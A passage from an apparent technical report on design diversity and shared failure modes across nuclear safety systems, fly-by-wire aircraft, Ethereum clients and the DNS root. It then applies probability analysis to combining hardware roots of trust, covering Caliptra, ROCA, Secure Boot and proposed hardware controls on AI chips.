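A backup can also reduce safety. A shared flaw can make equipment act when it should not, and a second system that can act by itself adds another source of false alarms. The NRC guide warns that when equipment starts only partly but reports success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if the equipment had not started at all.

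Dorman's proposal kept one requirement fixed, that the control room have displays and manual controls that the same failure was unlikely to disable. An industry group wanted to allow arguments from risk here too, but the staff thought this impractical. The commissioners' final version goes further than the staff proposed by letting an applicant suggest an alternative if the plant is equally safe.

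The rules may loosen again. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed regulation, would require designers to address common-cause failures but leave the method to guidance. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a much larger proposal in July 2026 would let applicants deviate from the NRC's general design criteria without seeking an exemption. Those criteria include the diversity rules for reactor control and protection. The Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported that regulators elsewhere agree that plants need some diversity but accept various ways of providing it.

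It is hard to tell how well the nuclear rules have worked because the failures they address are too rare for anyone to compare plants that have diverse backups with plants that do not. The rules' main achievement may be that they require owners to assume that all identical parts will fail at once and to explain what would happen next.

### Aircraft flight controls

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's movements of the controls into commands for the wings and tail. The aviation standard ARP 4754 encourages dissimilarity, the industry's word for diversity, because nobody can guarantee that the requirements of a complicated system are complete and correct. The standard does not prescribe a particular arrangement, but the maker has to analyse common causes of failure, including errors in requirements, compilers and maintenance, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.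 Dissimilarity gets credit only against the kinds of error that it covers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory compares four designs.

| Aircraft and year certified | Flight-control computers | Processors | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, 1988 | 2 primary, 3 secondary | Motorola 68010 and Intel 80186 | Thomson-CSF for one type, SFENA and Aerospatiale for the other |
| Airbus A340, 1992 | 3 primary, 2 secondary | Intel 80386 and Intel 80186 | Aerospatiale, with secondary hardware from Sextant Avionique |
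| Boeing 777, 1995 | 3 identical, each with 3 dissimilar processing lanes | Three different types | GEC-Marconi |
| Airbus A380, 2007 | 3 primary, 3 secondary | PowerPC and another type | Thales and Diehl Aerospace |

Each Airbus flight control computer has two halves. One calculates the commands, and the other checks them by calculating what they should be. On the A340, if the two results differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and a spare takes over. The tolerance is necessary because the halves read their sensors at slightly different moments and so never agree exactly.

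The A320 has four main flight-control programs, written by separate teams. In the primary computers, the commanding half is programmed in Pascal and the monitoring half in C. In the secondary computers, the commanding half is programmed in assembly language and the monitoring half in Pascal. The secondary computers also use different, simpler control rules, and the pilots have a mechanical backup. A mistake in one compiler or processor would therefore leave most of the system working.

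The two halves of a pair still follow the same functional requirements, so both can correctly implement a bad one. Something similar happened in October 2008 on a Qantas Airbus A330 over Western Australia. The A330's flight-control design is close to the A340's. One of the plane's three air-data units sent brief false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the primary computers' filtering method could not handle one pattern of these readings. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The paired computers did not prevent it, because the limitation was in the method and not in either team's code.

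Supplier diversity can also decrease over time. Two of the A320's suppliers, Thomson-CSF and SFENA, were part of Sextant Avionique by the time of the A340. On the A380 the suppliers are again different companies, but Thales, which makes the primary computer, owns part of Diehl Aerospace, which makes the secondary one. Oak Ridge notes that the two have separate management. Because ownership changes, a rule that counted suppliers by name would need frequent checking.

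Boeing put the differences within each computer. The 777's three flight computers are identical, but each contains three lanes with different processors. The computers share their results and use the median. If they calculate 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees for a control surface, the surface moves 2.1 degrees. If two computers make the same mistake and both calculate 9.0, it moves 9.0 degrees. Boeing's design goals were that no single fault, including a hardware fault common to several parts, should disable more than one flight computer or cause wrong commands to be sent without warning. Using three kinds of processor addresses the common hardware fault.

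The 777's software was probably much less diverse. Ken Garlington, a Lockheed engineer, recalled in a 1996 online discussion that all three lanes ran the same source code, compiled with three different compilers. Another participant disagreed, but Garlington's account fits later descriptions by Boeing's engineers. Boeing reportedly started with separate programming teams but gave this up because the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. Garlington doubted that diverse code was worth much and cited Knight and Leveson, but their results do not support so strong a conclusion.

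Little public information exists about what dissimilarity costs. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that the final version of the 777's main flight-control software arrived 11 months late, after scores of changes. The article suggests that the delay came from the difficulty of assembling and testing a very complex system, though the different processors may have added to the work. Airbus had to commission, test and maintain four programs where one might have been enough, but the cost per plane is modest for an aircraft that sells in the thousands.

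The diversity is also within each plane, and planes of the same model share the same designs. In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to change the software or hardware of one type of flight computer on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. One of these aircraft had suddenly lost height the month before, though the crew landed safely, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in that type of computer. Every plane had other flight computers, but thousands of planes still needed the same repair at once, as one would expect from Charney's example of an airline with a single type of aircraft.

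### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Participants called validators deposit its currency, ether, as security and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. Each validator uses two programs, called clients. The execution client computes the effects of the transactions, and the consensus client handles the voting. Independent teams have written at least five clients of each kind, in languages including Go, Rust, Java and C#.

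All the clients follow one specification. Its voting rules are written as a Python program that developers can run and that generates test cases for every client. Nobody can order a validator to use a particular client, so diversity depends on persuasion and self-interest.

A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it in the required rounds, normally within about 13 minutes. If a fault makes one client accept an invalid block that every other client rejects, the outcome depends on the share of votes cast by validators running the faulty client.

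| Share of validators using the faulty client | Valid chain | Invalid chain |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Keeps becoming final | Cannot become final |
| Between one third and two thirds | Stalls | Cannot become final |
| More than two thirds | Stalls | Can become final |

If a faulty client has a 20 percent share, the other 80 percent can finalize the valid chain without it. If it has 50 percent, neither side has enough votes to finalize a chain. The faulty client needs at least two-thirds to finalize an invalid chain by itself. These limits follow from the voting rule, unlike the 50 percent cap that the 2003 report proposed for operating systems.

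The network can recover from a stall. If a chain goes a few rounds without a final block, the protocol gradually reduces the deposits of validators that are not voting on it. If validators with 40 percent of the deposits are on the valid chain and those with 60 percent are not, the valid side can finalize blocks again once the second group's deposits have shrunk to a third of their size, because it then holds two-thirds of the total. The validators with the faulty client would lose two-thirds of their deposits, but the ledger would survive.

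An invalid final block is worse, because exchanges and other users treat a final payment as settled. Validators who voted for the block may also have to contradict their earlier votes to return to the valid chain. Validators who cast contradictory votes lose some or all of their deposits, and the penalty rises with the number of others punished at about the same time. A validator punished alone keeps most of its deposit, but if punished validators hold a third of all deposits, they lose their entire deposits.

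A validator that chooses a dominant client therefore risks its own deposit, which is a much stronger incentive to differ than desktop users had. Even so, surveys in early 2024 suggested that well over two-thirds of validators used one execution client, Geth. Its share fell after a public campaign, which suggests that many validators had not considered the risk before. These shares are estimates, because no central register records each validator's client.

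Most validators on a test network called Holesky voted for the wrong chain after developers activated an upgrade on 24 February 2025. They used Geth, Nethermind or Besu, three execution clients whose Holesky settings had the wrong address for the contract that records new deposits. These clients accepted a block that was invalid under the correct settings, while two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. Many validators then could not switch to the correct chain without risking a penalty, and Holesky did not finalize blocks again until 10 March. The ether on a test network has no value, and the main network did not have the wrong setting.

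Separate teams had written the three clients, so a cap on each client's share would not necessarily have helped. Three clients with 25 percent each would satisfy any reasonable cap, but their combined share would exceed two-thirds. The disagreement between clients still gave developers immediate evidence that something was wrong, which they would not have had if all five clients had used the wrong address.

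Ethereum's main network had a client failure on 4 December 2025, a few hours after another upgrade. Votes from computers that had fallen behind made Prysm, a consensus client, rebuild old records repeatedly until it ran out of capacity. Prysm's developers reported that the share of validators taking part fell to about 75 percent. Over roughly four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks were missing, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. The chain kept finalizing blocks because participation stayed above the required two-thirds.

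Around a fifth of validators used Prysm. Estimates from the same month put Lighthouse, another consensus client, at about half. Diversity protected the network in December because the fault happened to be in one of the smaller clients. The same fault in Lighthouse would have stalled the network, although a client that merely stops cannot finalize an invalid chain.

### The DNS root

The domain name system, or DNS, turns names such as example.org into internet addresses. Lookups start at its root servers, which twelve organisations run under 13 names. Guidelines for these operators, published in 2000, did not specify any hardware, operating system or server program, on the grounds that variation would make the whole system more robust. At the time, nearly all the operators used the program BIND. In 2003 RIPE NCC, the European address registry, moved its root server to NSD, which a Dutch laboratory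 had written without BIND's code, and some operators now run several programs side by side. A flaw in one program should therefore leave many servers working. However, all the operators still publish the same root file, and since 2010 its signatures have depended on a single master key.

### When a requirement to differ can work

Bishop describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, with more diversity where the uncertainty or possible harm is greater. That explains why nuclear and aircraft engineers want it, but a requirement for diversity also needs people who can meet it and a way to check whether they have. The cases differ most in how people detect when two designs disagree.

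| Case | What people compare | When a disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | Mainly designs and analyses | During review, if at all |
| Airbus flight control | Two sets of commands | Within moments, in flight |
| Ethereum | Verdicts on the same block | Usually within minutes |
| DNS root | Answers to the same question | Whenever somebody asks two servers |

Comparing outputs is easy for Ethereum and the DNS because several programs receive the same input and there is one right answer. It is harder in an aircraft, where the answers differ slightly and engineers have to choose a tolerance. If it is too low, healthy computers disconnect themselves, and if it is too high, a real fault lasts longer. In a nuclear plant, two systems may perform different functions, such as inserting rods and adding boron, so there may be no matching outputs to compare. The regulator has to judge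 from documents whether the systems are independent, and a rule that settles this is much harder to write. That difficulty is probably one reason the NRC now accepts other evidence.

A precise specification lets separate teams write programs that can be compared because they should agree, but the programs will also share any error in the specification. Boeing's experience suggests that when requirements are less clear, teams that keep asking the same customer to clarify them end up with the same interpretation.

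Having a small number of expert operators also helps. Twelve organisations can discuss which programs to run, and the NRC can review reactors one application at a time. Ethereum has far more validators, but professional firms run many of them and can switch clients in days. In each case, the people who choose the software know what it is and can get expert help when two versions disagree.

Phones and laptops have billions of owners, most of whom do not know who designed the security chip and could not replace it. A rule could apply instead to the few companies that make these chips, which are as expert as any aircraft supplier. The chipmakers could work from a precise specification, since attestation must follow a common format that remote parties can understand. But they keep many of their designs secret, and separate brands can license the same circuit or code. A regulator would need access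 to the designs to know whether two chips were independent. The NRC guide similarly includes questions about shared parts and tools.

Ethereum clients can easily test whether they agree, and this condition is the hardest to reproduce elsewhere. If one client accepts a bad block, others can check the same block and reject it. But when a phone attests to its software, no other phone can repeat the measurement, and the remote party can't tell a forged report with a valid signature from a genuine one. Prysm's fault showed up as missing votes within hours, while a flaw that let one brand of chip sign false reports might cause no visible disagreement for years.

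## How several roots of trust can be combined

If a forger has broken one root of trust, a second, unbroken root could help the remote party detect a forged attestation. How much it helps depends on how much the two roots have in common and on what the remote party does when they disagree.

### From the first instruction to the verifier

A malicious program could report that it is harmless, so a remote party cannot rely on a computer's software to describe itself. A chain of trust avoids this problem by starting with code that nobody can change. Each program then records the identity of the next one before starting it.

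CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies such a chain in detail. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into larger data-centre chips, such as processors and AI accelerators. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. In the factory, the chip receives a random secret and derives an identity key from it. The maker signs a certificate for this key.
2. Each time the chip starts, it first runs a small program in read-only memory (ROM), which never changes.
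3. The hardware uses the secret to derive the identity key again, then clears the secret so that later programs cannot read it.
4. The ROM program checks the signature on the next program, computes its fingerprint and signs a certificate that includes the fingerprint. That program then certifies the one after it.
5. The last program in the chain signs an attestation and sends it out with all the certificates.
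6. The verifier, meaning the remote party, follows the certificates back to the maker's own and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

Each stage also gets a new secret, computed from the one before:

new secret = HMAC(old secret, fingerprint of the next program).

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret with other data in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The stage's signing key comes from its new secret, so altering even one instruction in a program changes both its key and the fingerprint in its certificate.

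According to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022), attestation guarantees that the code a device runs is genuine. Genuine code can still have flaws. The guarantee also depends on the ROM program, the identity key and the maker's certificate, which the chain itself does not check.

### What devices share

Each chip has its own identity key, but large numbers of chips usually share everything else in the chain.

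| What devices share | What one failure could allow | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Theft of the key from any device with that design | Work around the flaw or replace the chips |
| Start-up code | False fingerprints from any device with that code | Update the code, or replace the chips if it is in ROM |
| Signing authority | Valid certificates for devices that do not exist | Cancel the old certificate and certify honest devices again |
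| Verifier | Wrong decisions about every device it checks | Correct the verifier |

Sharing a verifier reduces the work of checking several kinds of device. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own attestation method, which causes trouble for anyone with mixed hardware. Online services such as Intel Trust Authority check several platforms for their customers. If everyone used the same service, a mistake there could undo the benefit of having different roots of trust in the devices.

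### Four arrangements

With partitioned roots, each device has one root, but different groups of devices have different ones. For example, three phone makers could each use a separately designed security chip.

With any-one roots, approval from one root is enough. Web browsers work this way. A browser has a list of certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, and it accepts a certificate from any of them.

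With all-required roots, every root must approve. Caliptra works this way for its own firmware, which both the chip's maker and the chip's owner must sign. The owner can veto firmware only if the chip permanently stores a fingerprint of the owner's key. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file and reports which key it found. Caliptra also signs each certificate with two signature methods, one of which should withstand quantum computers. A verifier that checks both signatures is protected if someone breaks only one method.

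With threshold roots, at least k of n roots must approve. Any-one roots are the case where k is 1, and all-required roots are the case where k equals n.

### Three roots in numbers

Suppose there are three independent roots. For each one, over some period, there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker learns to forge its approval and a 2 percent chance that it is unavailable, perhaps because its hardware fails or its certificate expires.

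| Arrangement | Chance of a forgery | Chance that honest devices fail |
|---|---|---|
| One root | 1% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0008% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 5.88% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

With any-one roots, an attacker succeeds unless all three roots hold, so the chance of forgery is 1 − 0.99³. Honest devices fail only if all three roots are unavailable at once, which has a probability of 0.02³. All-required roots reverse the two calculations, giving 0.01³ for forgery and 1 − 0.98³ for unavailability. For two of three, the chance of forgery is

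3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

where the first term covers exactly two broken roots and the second covers three. The same formula with 0.02 and 0.98 gives the chance that at least two roots are unavailable.

Adding roots can weaken security if a system accepts any one of them. Going from one root to three nearly triples the chance of forgery, and the chance keeps rising as more are added. With 100 roots, each with a 1 percent risk, the chance that an attacker can forge at least one is 63 percent. Requiring all three roots makes forgery far harder, but it fails honest users almost three times as often as a single root does. Of these arrangements, only requiring any two of the three improves on a single root in both respects.

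The certificate authority eMudhra caused the kind of failure that can occur when a system accepts approval from any one of its trusted roots. A researcher found that eight of eMudhra's private signing keys were so weak that anyone could have guessed them. According to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*, browsers and operating systems would have accepted a certificate forged with one of these keys as legitimate. Six of the keys could have helped an attacker impersonate websites, and the other two could have made malicious software look as if it came from a trusted developer. Even websites that had never dealt with eMudhra were exposed, because their visitors' browsers trusted it.

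The any-one arrangement also made the repair easier, because Microsoft, Mozilla, Google and Apple could block the faulty certificates while other authorities carried on as usual. TecnoAndroid's *Windows revoca i certificati eMudhra con chiavi compromesse* reports that Microsoft went further in October 2026 and removed seven related certificates from Windows' list of trusted ones. Organisations that depended on those certificates might have to replace them, but nobody else had to.

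Partitioned roots are harder to place in the table because their risk depends on who bears it. The owner of a device faces the same risks as with one root, 1 and 2 percent. There is a 2.97 percent chance that at least one of the three groups is exposed and a 0.0001 percent chance that all of them are. A verifier that accepts devices from every group faces the 2.97 percent risk, as in an any-one arrangement, because someone who breaks one root can pose as a device from that group. The verifier can avoid this only if it knows which group each device should belong to, as an employer does with the laptops it has issued.

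### When the roots share a weakness

The very low figure for all-required roots assumes that the roots fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each root's forgery risk comes from a cause common to all three, as in the earlier example of three platforms. All three then have a 0.1 percent chance of failing together, which raises the chance of forgery with all-required roots from 0.0001 percent to about 0.1 percent. This is a thousand times higher than with independent roots and only ten times lower than with a single root.

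With the same shared cause, requiring two of three roots gives a forgery risk of about 0.12 percent. Requiring all three would reduce this to 0.10 percent but raise the chance of failing honest devices from 0.12 to 5.88 percent. That would be worthwhile only if a forgery did about 240 times as much harm as an outage. Adding more roots does not help much either. Requiring three of five would cut the forgery risk to 0.001 percent if the roots were fully independent, but with a tenth of the risk shared it would still be about 0.1 percent.

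Roots can also become unavailable for a shared reason. For example, certificates issued on the same day for the same number of years expire together. Suppose each of three roots has a 2 percent chance of being unavailable, and the system accepts a device if any one root vouches for it. If the failures are independent, the system rejects honest devices about 0.0008 percent of the time. If a tenth of the 2 percent risk is common to all three roots, that rises to about 0.2 percent.

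A forgery often leads to an outage, because verifiers stop accepting a root once it is known to be broken. A system that requires every root then stops working until the broken one is replaced. A system that requires any two of three roots keeps working, but it now needs both of the remaining roots, so its chance of failing an honest device rises from 0.12 to 3.96 percent until a third root is added.

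### How to test for independence

Six questions about each pair of roots can reveal causes of failure that they share.

| Test | Question | Possible shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Did the same team design both? | The same mistake in both designs |
| Code | Do both run any of the same start-up code? | One exploit that works on both |
| Cryptographic library | Do both use the same code to make keys or check signatures? | Weak keys or forged signatures |
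| Foundry | Does the same factory make both? | Stolen, copied or altered secrets |
| Signing authority | Does the same organisation certify both? | One stolen signing key |
| Jurisdiction | Can one government give orders to both makers? | A legal order to sign something false or to stop signing |

One shared dependency can cancel the benefit of several differences. Three roots with different designers, code and factories will still fail together if one company signs for all of them and loses its key. Giving a pair of roots a point for each difference and approving it above a certain score would therefore be a mistake. American nuclear regulators similarly refuse to accept a diversity score as the only justification for a design.

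Two brands of root of trust with different designs could both be exposed if one factory loaded the secrets for both, a risk that is easy to overlook. The Caliptra specification advises chip makers to consider whether anything in the manufacturing process could put the same secret into several devices or leak it.

Jurisdiction differs from the other tests because the danger is a lawful order, which examining the chip would not reveal. The best way to combine roots also depends on the threat. Suppose three roots are under three governments, each of which can force its own company to sign. If the system accepts a signature from any one root, any of the governments can arrange a forgery. If it requires all three, no government can arrange a forgery alone, but each can shut the system down. If it requires two of the three, no government can do either without another's help.

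The source of each root's information also matters. In one of Caliptra's two modes, other firmware on the chip measures most of the programs and passes the results to Caliptra, which signs them. The specification lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as a threat and gives no countermeasure in that entry. A second root that signed the same measurements would add a signature but would not check whether the measurements were true.

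### Caliptra, one design with many signers

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, took it on in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). The four companies are competitors, and they decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the slides in *Caliptra* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). If each has one vote, three of the four must agree, so no company can change the design alone. However, this does not give devices several roots of trust.

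The project deliberately aims for sameness. Its specification says that companies should adopt the circuit and firmware code unmodified, to avoid common mistakes and the need to start from scratch. This is the strongest argument for a shared root. A company working alone might make an error that nobody outside ever sees, whereas anyone can examine Caliptra. The developers write its firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and outside auditors review the work. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) describes an early review that Microsoft commissioned.

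Suppose a verifier requires approval from two Caliptra chips of the same version, one made by AMD and one by Nvidia. The pair would fail the tests for designer, code and cryptographic library, and also the test for jurisdiction, because both companies are American. It would pass the test for signing authority, because each company certifies its own chips. The foundries might differ, since the project leaves manufacturing to each company. Requiring both approvals would protect the verifier if someone stole AMD's signing key, but it might give no protection against a flaw in the ROM that the chips share.

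Such a flaw became public in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes a mistake in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the ROM. During an update, an attacker could replace firmware after Caliptra had checked it but before Caliptra loaded it. Attestations would still contain the fingerprint of the original firmware, so a verifier that did everything correctly could accept the compromised device.

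The attack was difficult because the attacker already had to control the firmware of another controller on the same chip, and that controller needed access to memory that the chip's maker had left unprotected. Caliptra's developers rated the flaw medium severity. Their 2025 schedule put the release of version 2.1 in September, so probably few finished chips contained the faulty ROM. The flaw got through despite open code, a memory-safe language and outside audits. These measures probably make mistakes rarer, but any that remain reach every company that uses the design.

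The entry also suggests that chips with a common design can still vary. Other versions of the ROM did not have the flaw, and makers who had protected the memory involved should have been safe. Two Caliptra chips of different versions may therefore be more independent than one would expect from their shared name, though nobody designed them to be.

Caliptra offers owners a partial alternative to the maker's certificate. An owner can permanently store extra random data in a new chip, which gives the chip a second identity key. Someone who stole the chip's original secret before delivery could not derive this key. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced a talk on a specification that would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own certificates in a standard way.

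Both methods add a signing authority but leave the design and code unchanged. The owner also has to register the second identity safely. Caliptra's specification warns that someone who has stolen the original secret could use the maker's certificate to vouch for a false second identity. Unless the owner has other evidence that the new identity is genuine, such as having set up the chip in person, it would only be as reliable as the first.

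### ROCA, many brands with one library

Infineon, a German chip maker, supplies security chips to many other companies. In October 2017 researchers announced that a software library in some of these chips had been making weak keys. The library was used in smartcards, security tokens and other secure hardware, according to *ROCA* (2017), a page by CRoCS, the security research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic.

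The keys were for RSA, in which the private key depends on two large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. RSA is secure because nobody can work out the primes from the product in a reasonable time, but Infineon's library chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made this practical for common key lengths. An attacker needed only the public key, which people normally share freely.

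The affected chips dated from as early as 2012, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu published fixes or guidance. SecurityWeek put the number of affected products in the millions. Security chips in computers from HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu could therefore all have contained the same faulty library, a connection that the test for cryptographic libraries would have revealed. The network equipment in Geer's ASN.1 example had a similar problem.

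Unique keys gave no protection because the flaw was in how the devices generated them. Certification gave none either. Qualys notes that affected devices had passed FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, two widely used security evaluations. Certification under two separate schemes is therefore poor evidence that a root is sound, and no evidence that two roots are independent.

A second signature might have helped if the device had made it using a different mathematical method and a key generated by code from another source. A verifier that required both signatures could then have detected a forger who had only the RSA key. Caliptra's double signatures follow a similar principle, but the same Caliptra design generates both keys, so a flaw in the random numbers used for both could weaken them together.

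In Estonia, the flaw disrupted availability. The country's national identity cards used the Infineon chips, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reports that the government decided to update 760,000 cards. The authorities blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November and began replacing their certificates. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that officials had found no evidence of identity theft. Cardholders still could not use their certificates until they got new ones. A second root from the same library would have been blocked for the same reason, so an any-one arrangement of the two would not have kept services running.

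### Secure Boot, many makers with one signer

Secure Boot is a PC firmware feature that checks signatures on programs that run before the operating system. The PC is its own verifier and blocks any program that fails the check. Secure Boot does not send an attestation to anyone.

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that the PC's manufacturer usually holds the top key, which determines who may change two lists. One list contains the certificates that the PC trusts, and the other contains programs and certificates that it must reject. Microsoft can update both lists, and so can anyone else whose key the manufacturer has added for that purpose. According to a reader's comment on LWN, a Linux news site, a program needs a signature from at least one trusted certificate. Secure Boot is therefore an any-one arrangement both for running programs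 and for changing the lists. If Microsoft and the manufacturer can each change the lists, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of losing its key to an attacker, the chance that an attacker can change them is 1.99 percent.

Microsoft says that all Windows devices have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot was introduced. This makes PCs almost the reverse of Caliptra chips. Two PCs from competing manufacturers may have different circuits and firmware, so they could pass the tests for designer and code, but they fail the tests for signing authority and jurisdiction.

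Linux also depends on Microsoft's signature, because a Linux system usually starts through a small program called shim, which Microsoft signs with a certificate for other companies' software. According to a passage quoted on the Fedora devel mailing list, a customer who wants to run only one version of Linux ends up trusting all of them. A flaw in any signed version can then help an attacker get past Secure Boot on a PC that has never run that version.

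The list of rejected programs therefore matters as much as the list of trusted certificates. Windows Latest (2026), a news site, describes BlackLotus, malware that researchers discovered in 2023. It got past Secure Boot on fully patched Windows 11 computers by using older, flawed start-up programs whose signatures the computers still accepted. Microsoft later revoked those signatures.

Three of Microsoft's certificates from 2011 expired in 2026, so nearly every PC needed new ones at about the same time.

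| Certificate's purpose | Expired in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signing changes to the trusted and rejected lists | 24 June |
| Signing other companies' start-up programs | 27 June |
| Signing the program that starts Windows | 19 October |

No attacker was involved. PCs without the new certificates still started and received ordinary Windows updates, but they could no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the rejected list. An outdated PC would thus look normal to its owner while becoming easier to attack.

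Nuno Costa of Microsoft called the replacement of the Secure Boot certificates "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem" in Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). Most PCs could get the new certificates through Windows updates, but some first needed new firmware from their manufacturer. In July, after two of the three old certificates had expired, Microsoft was still telling customers that the work would continue for months.

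Linux users had a different problem because Microsoft was late to start signing with its new certificate. The wiki of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, cites a rule of thumb that replacement should begin halfway through a certificate's life. For certificates that lasted from 2011 to 2026, that would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but did not start signing shim with the new certificate until October 2025. By then, manufacturers were already shipping, or about to ship, machines that trusted only the new certificates and would not start older Linux software.

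Debian responded with a version of shim that has both signatures. Since a PC needs to recognise only one, shim should start on almost any machine, old or new, although Debian expects that faulty firmware will cause a few to reject it. The any-one arrangement works well here because the two signatures protect users during the change from one certificate to the other, but they add no independence, since Microsoft made both.

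Microsoft also used the replacement to narrow what each certificate permits. The 2011 certificate for other companies' software covered both start-up programs and the code built into add-on hardware such as graphics cards. Two new certificates now cover these separately, so a server's owner can trust a graphics card's code without also trusting every version of Linux. The extra certificate reduces risk here because it splits an existing permission, and owners can leave out the part a PC does not need.

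## Should hardware rules for all computers require several roots of trust?

Secure Boot controls only which programs a PC may start. Researchers have proposed hardware that would also prove to outsiders how someone is using an AI chip, or stop the chip if its owner breaks a rule. These proposals concern a small number of very powerful chips. A similar rule for every computer would need a root of trust in billions of devices, and somebody would have to decide whether all those devices should have the same root of trust.

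### What researchers propose for AI chips

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data entering or leaving the AI chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses in it.

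Two governments might agree, for example, that neither will train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. The guarantee processors in a data centre would count the operations, combine their counts and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. The statement would not reveal the total or anything else about the model. The processors could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner, by a group of states voting together, or by someone in between. To keep the rules current, a processor might block its chip unless the owner installed new firmware every three months.

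Rival states would have to trust these devices, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, with a supply chain that all parties can monitor to their satisfaction. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says flexHEGs still need research and development, and describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. It also notes that the proposal recommends building the processor from an open design such as Caliptra. If Caliptra were used, a flaw in its ROM could undermine a treaty as well as data-centre security.

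A guarantee processor can be separate from the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chip-adjacent devices that technicians could add to existing machines, for instance by plugging a card into a spare slot or replacing the network card. These would need less help from the chip's maker and could be ready sooner, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

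Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of small authorization blocks across the AI chip itself. Each block controls something the chip needs, such as the routing of data, and works like this:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block has no permission to operate.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
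3. The authorizer signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks a block would probably need more than 40,000 if it included protection against physical attacks.

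### Are thousands of blocks diverse?

In Petrie's main design, every block has the same circuit and public key. This redundancy works well against an attacker who has to defeat the blocks one at a time. Suppose an attacker with a laser can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time. If the chip needs every block, the chance of succeeding with all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about one in 22,000.

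The copies do not protect against a mistake in the circuit that checks licences. If that circuit accepts a certain kind of forged signature, a program can forge 10,000 licences almost as easily as one. The copies also do not help if someone steals the authorizer's private key. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it in a finished chip.

Petrie recognises this and suggests adding blocks of other designs. Some would use different signature methods. Others would replace random numbers with a counter, or the public key with a secret key shared with the authorizer. The most unusual would use no cryptography. Each of these would store 10,000 secret bits that the authorizer also knows, and a licence would consist of 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie estimates that after 100 licences an attacker could know half the bits and would have to guess the other 25 in each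 request, which takes about a year at one guess a second. This is probably too optimistic. If an attacker can get a new request after each wrong guess, some requests will be mostly for known bits, and the average time falls to about 20 days.

With such a mixture, the blocks would be diverse as well as redundant. If the chip needs every type, they form an all-required arrangement, in which a fault in any one type can stop the chip for honest users. If each of four types has a 1 percent chance of such a fault, honest owners have a 3.9 percent chance of losing their chips. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use and expects standard chip testing to reduce the risk.

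The different types would still share a factory, a chip designer and an authorizer. Petrie suggests guarding against theft of the authorizer's keys by requiring several parties to cooperate to use them and by giving different batches of chips different keys.

### From AI chips to every device

According to figures cited by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips. They use this to argue that rules for AI chips need have little effect on anything else. Many of the other chips are too simple to count as computers, but a rule for phones and laptops would clearly affect far more devices.

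There seems to be little research on extending hardware rules to every device. Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms, nearly all of them for AI chips and the data centres that house them, and mentions smaller devices only in passing. Petrie and colleagues say one limitation of flexHEGs is that they could govern only frontier AI.

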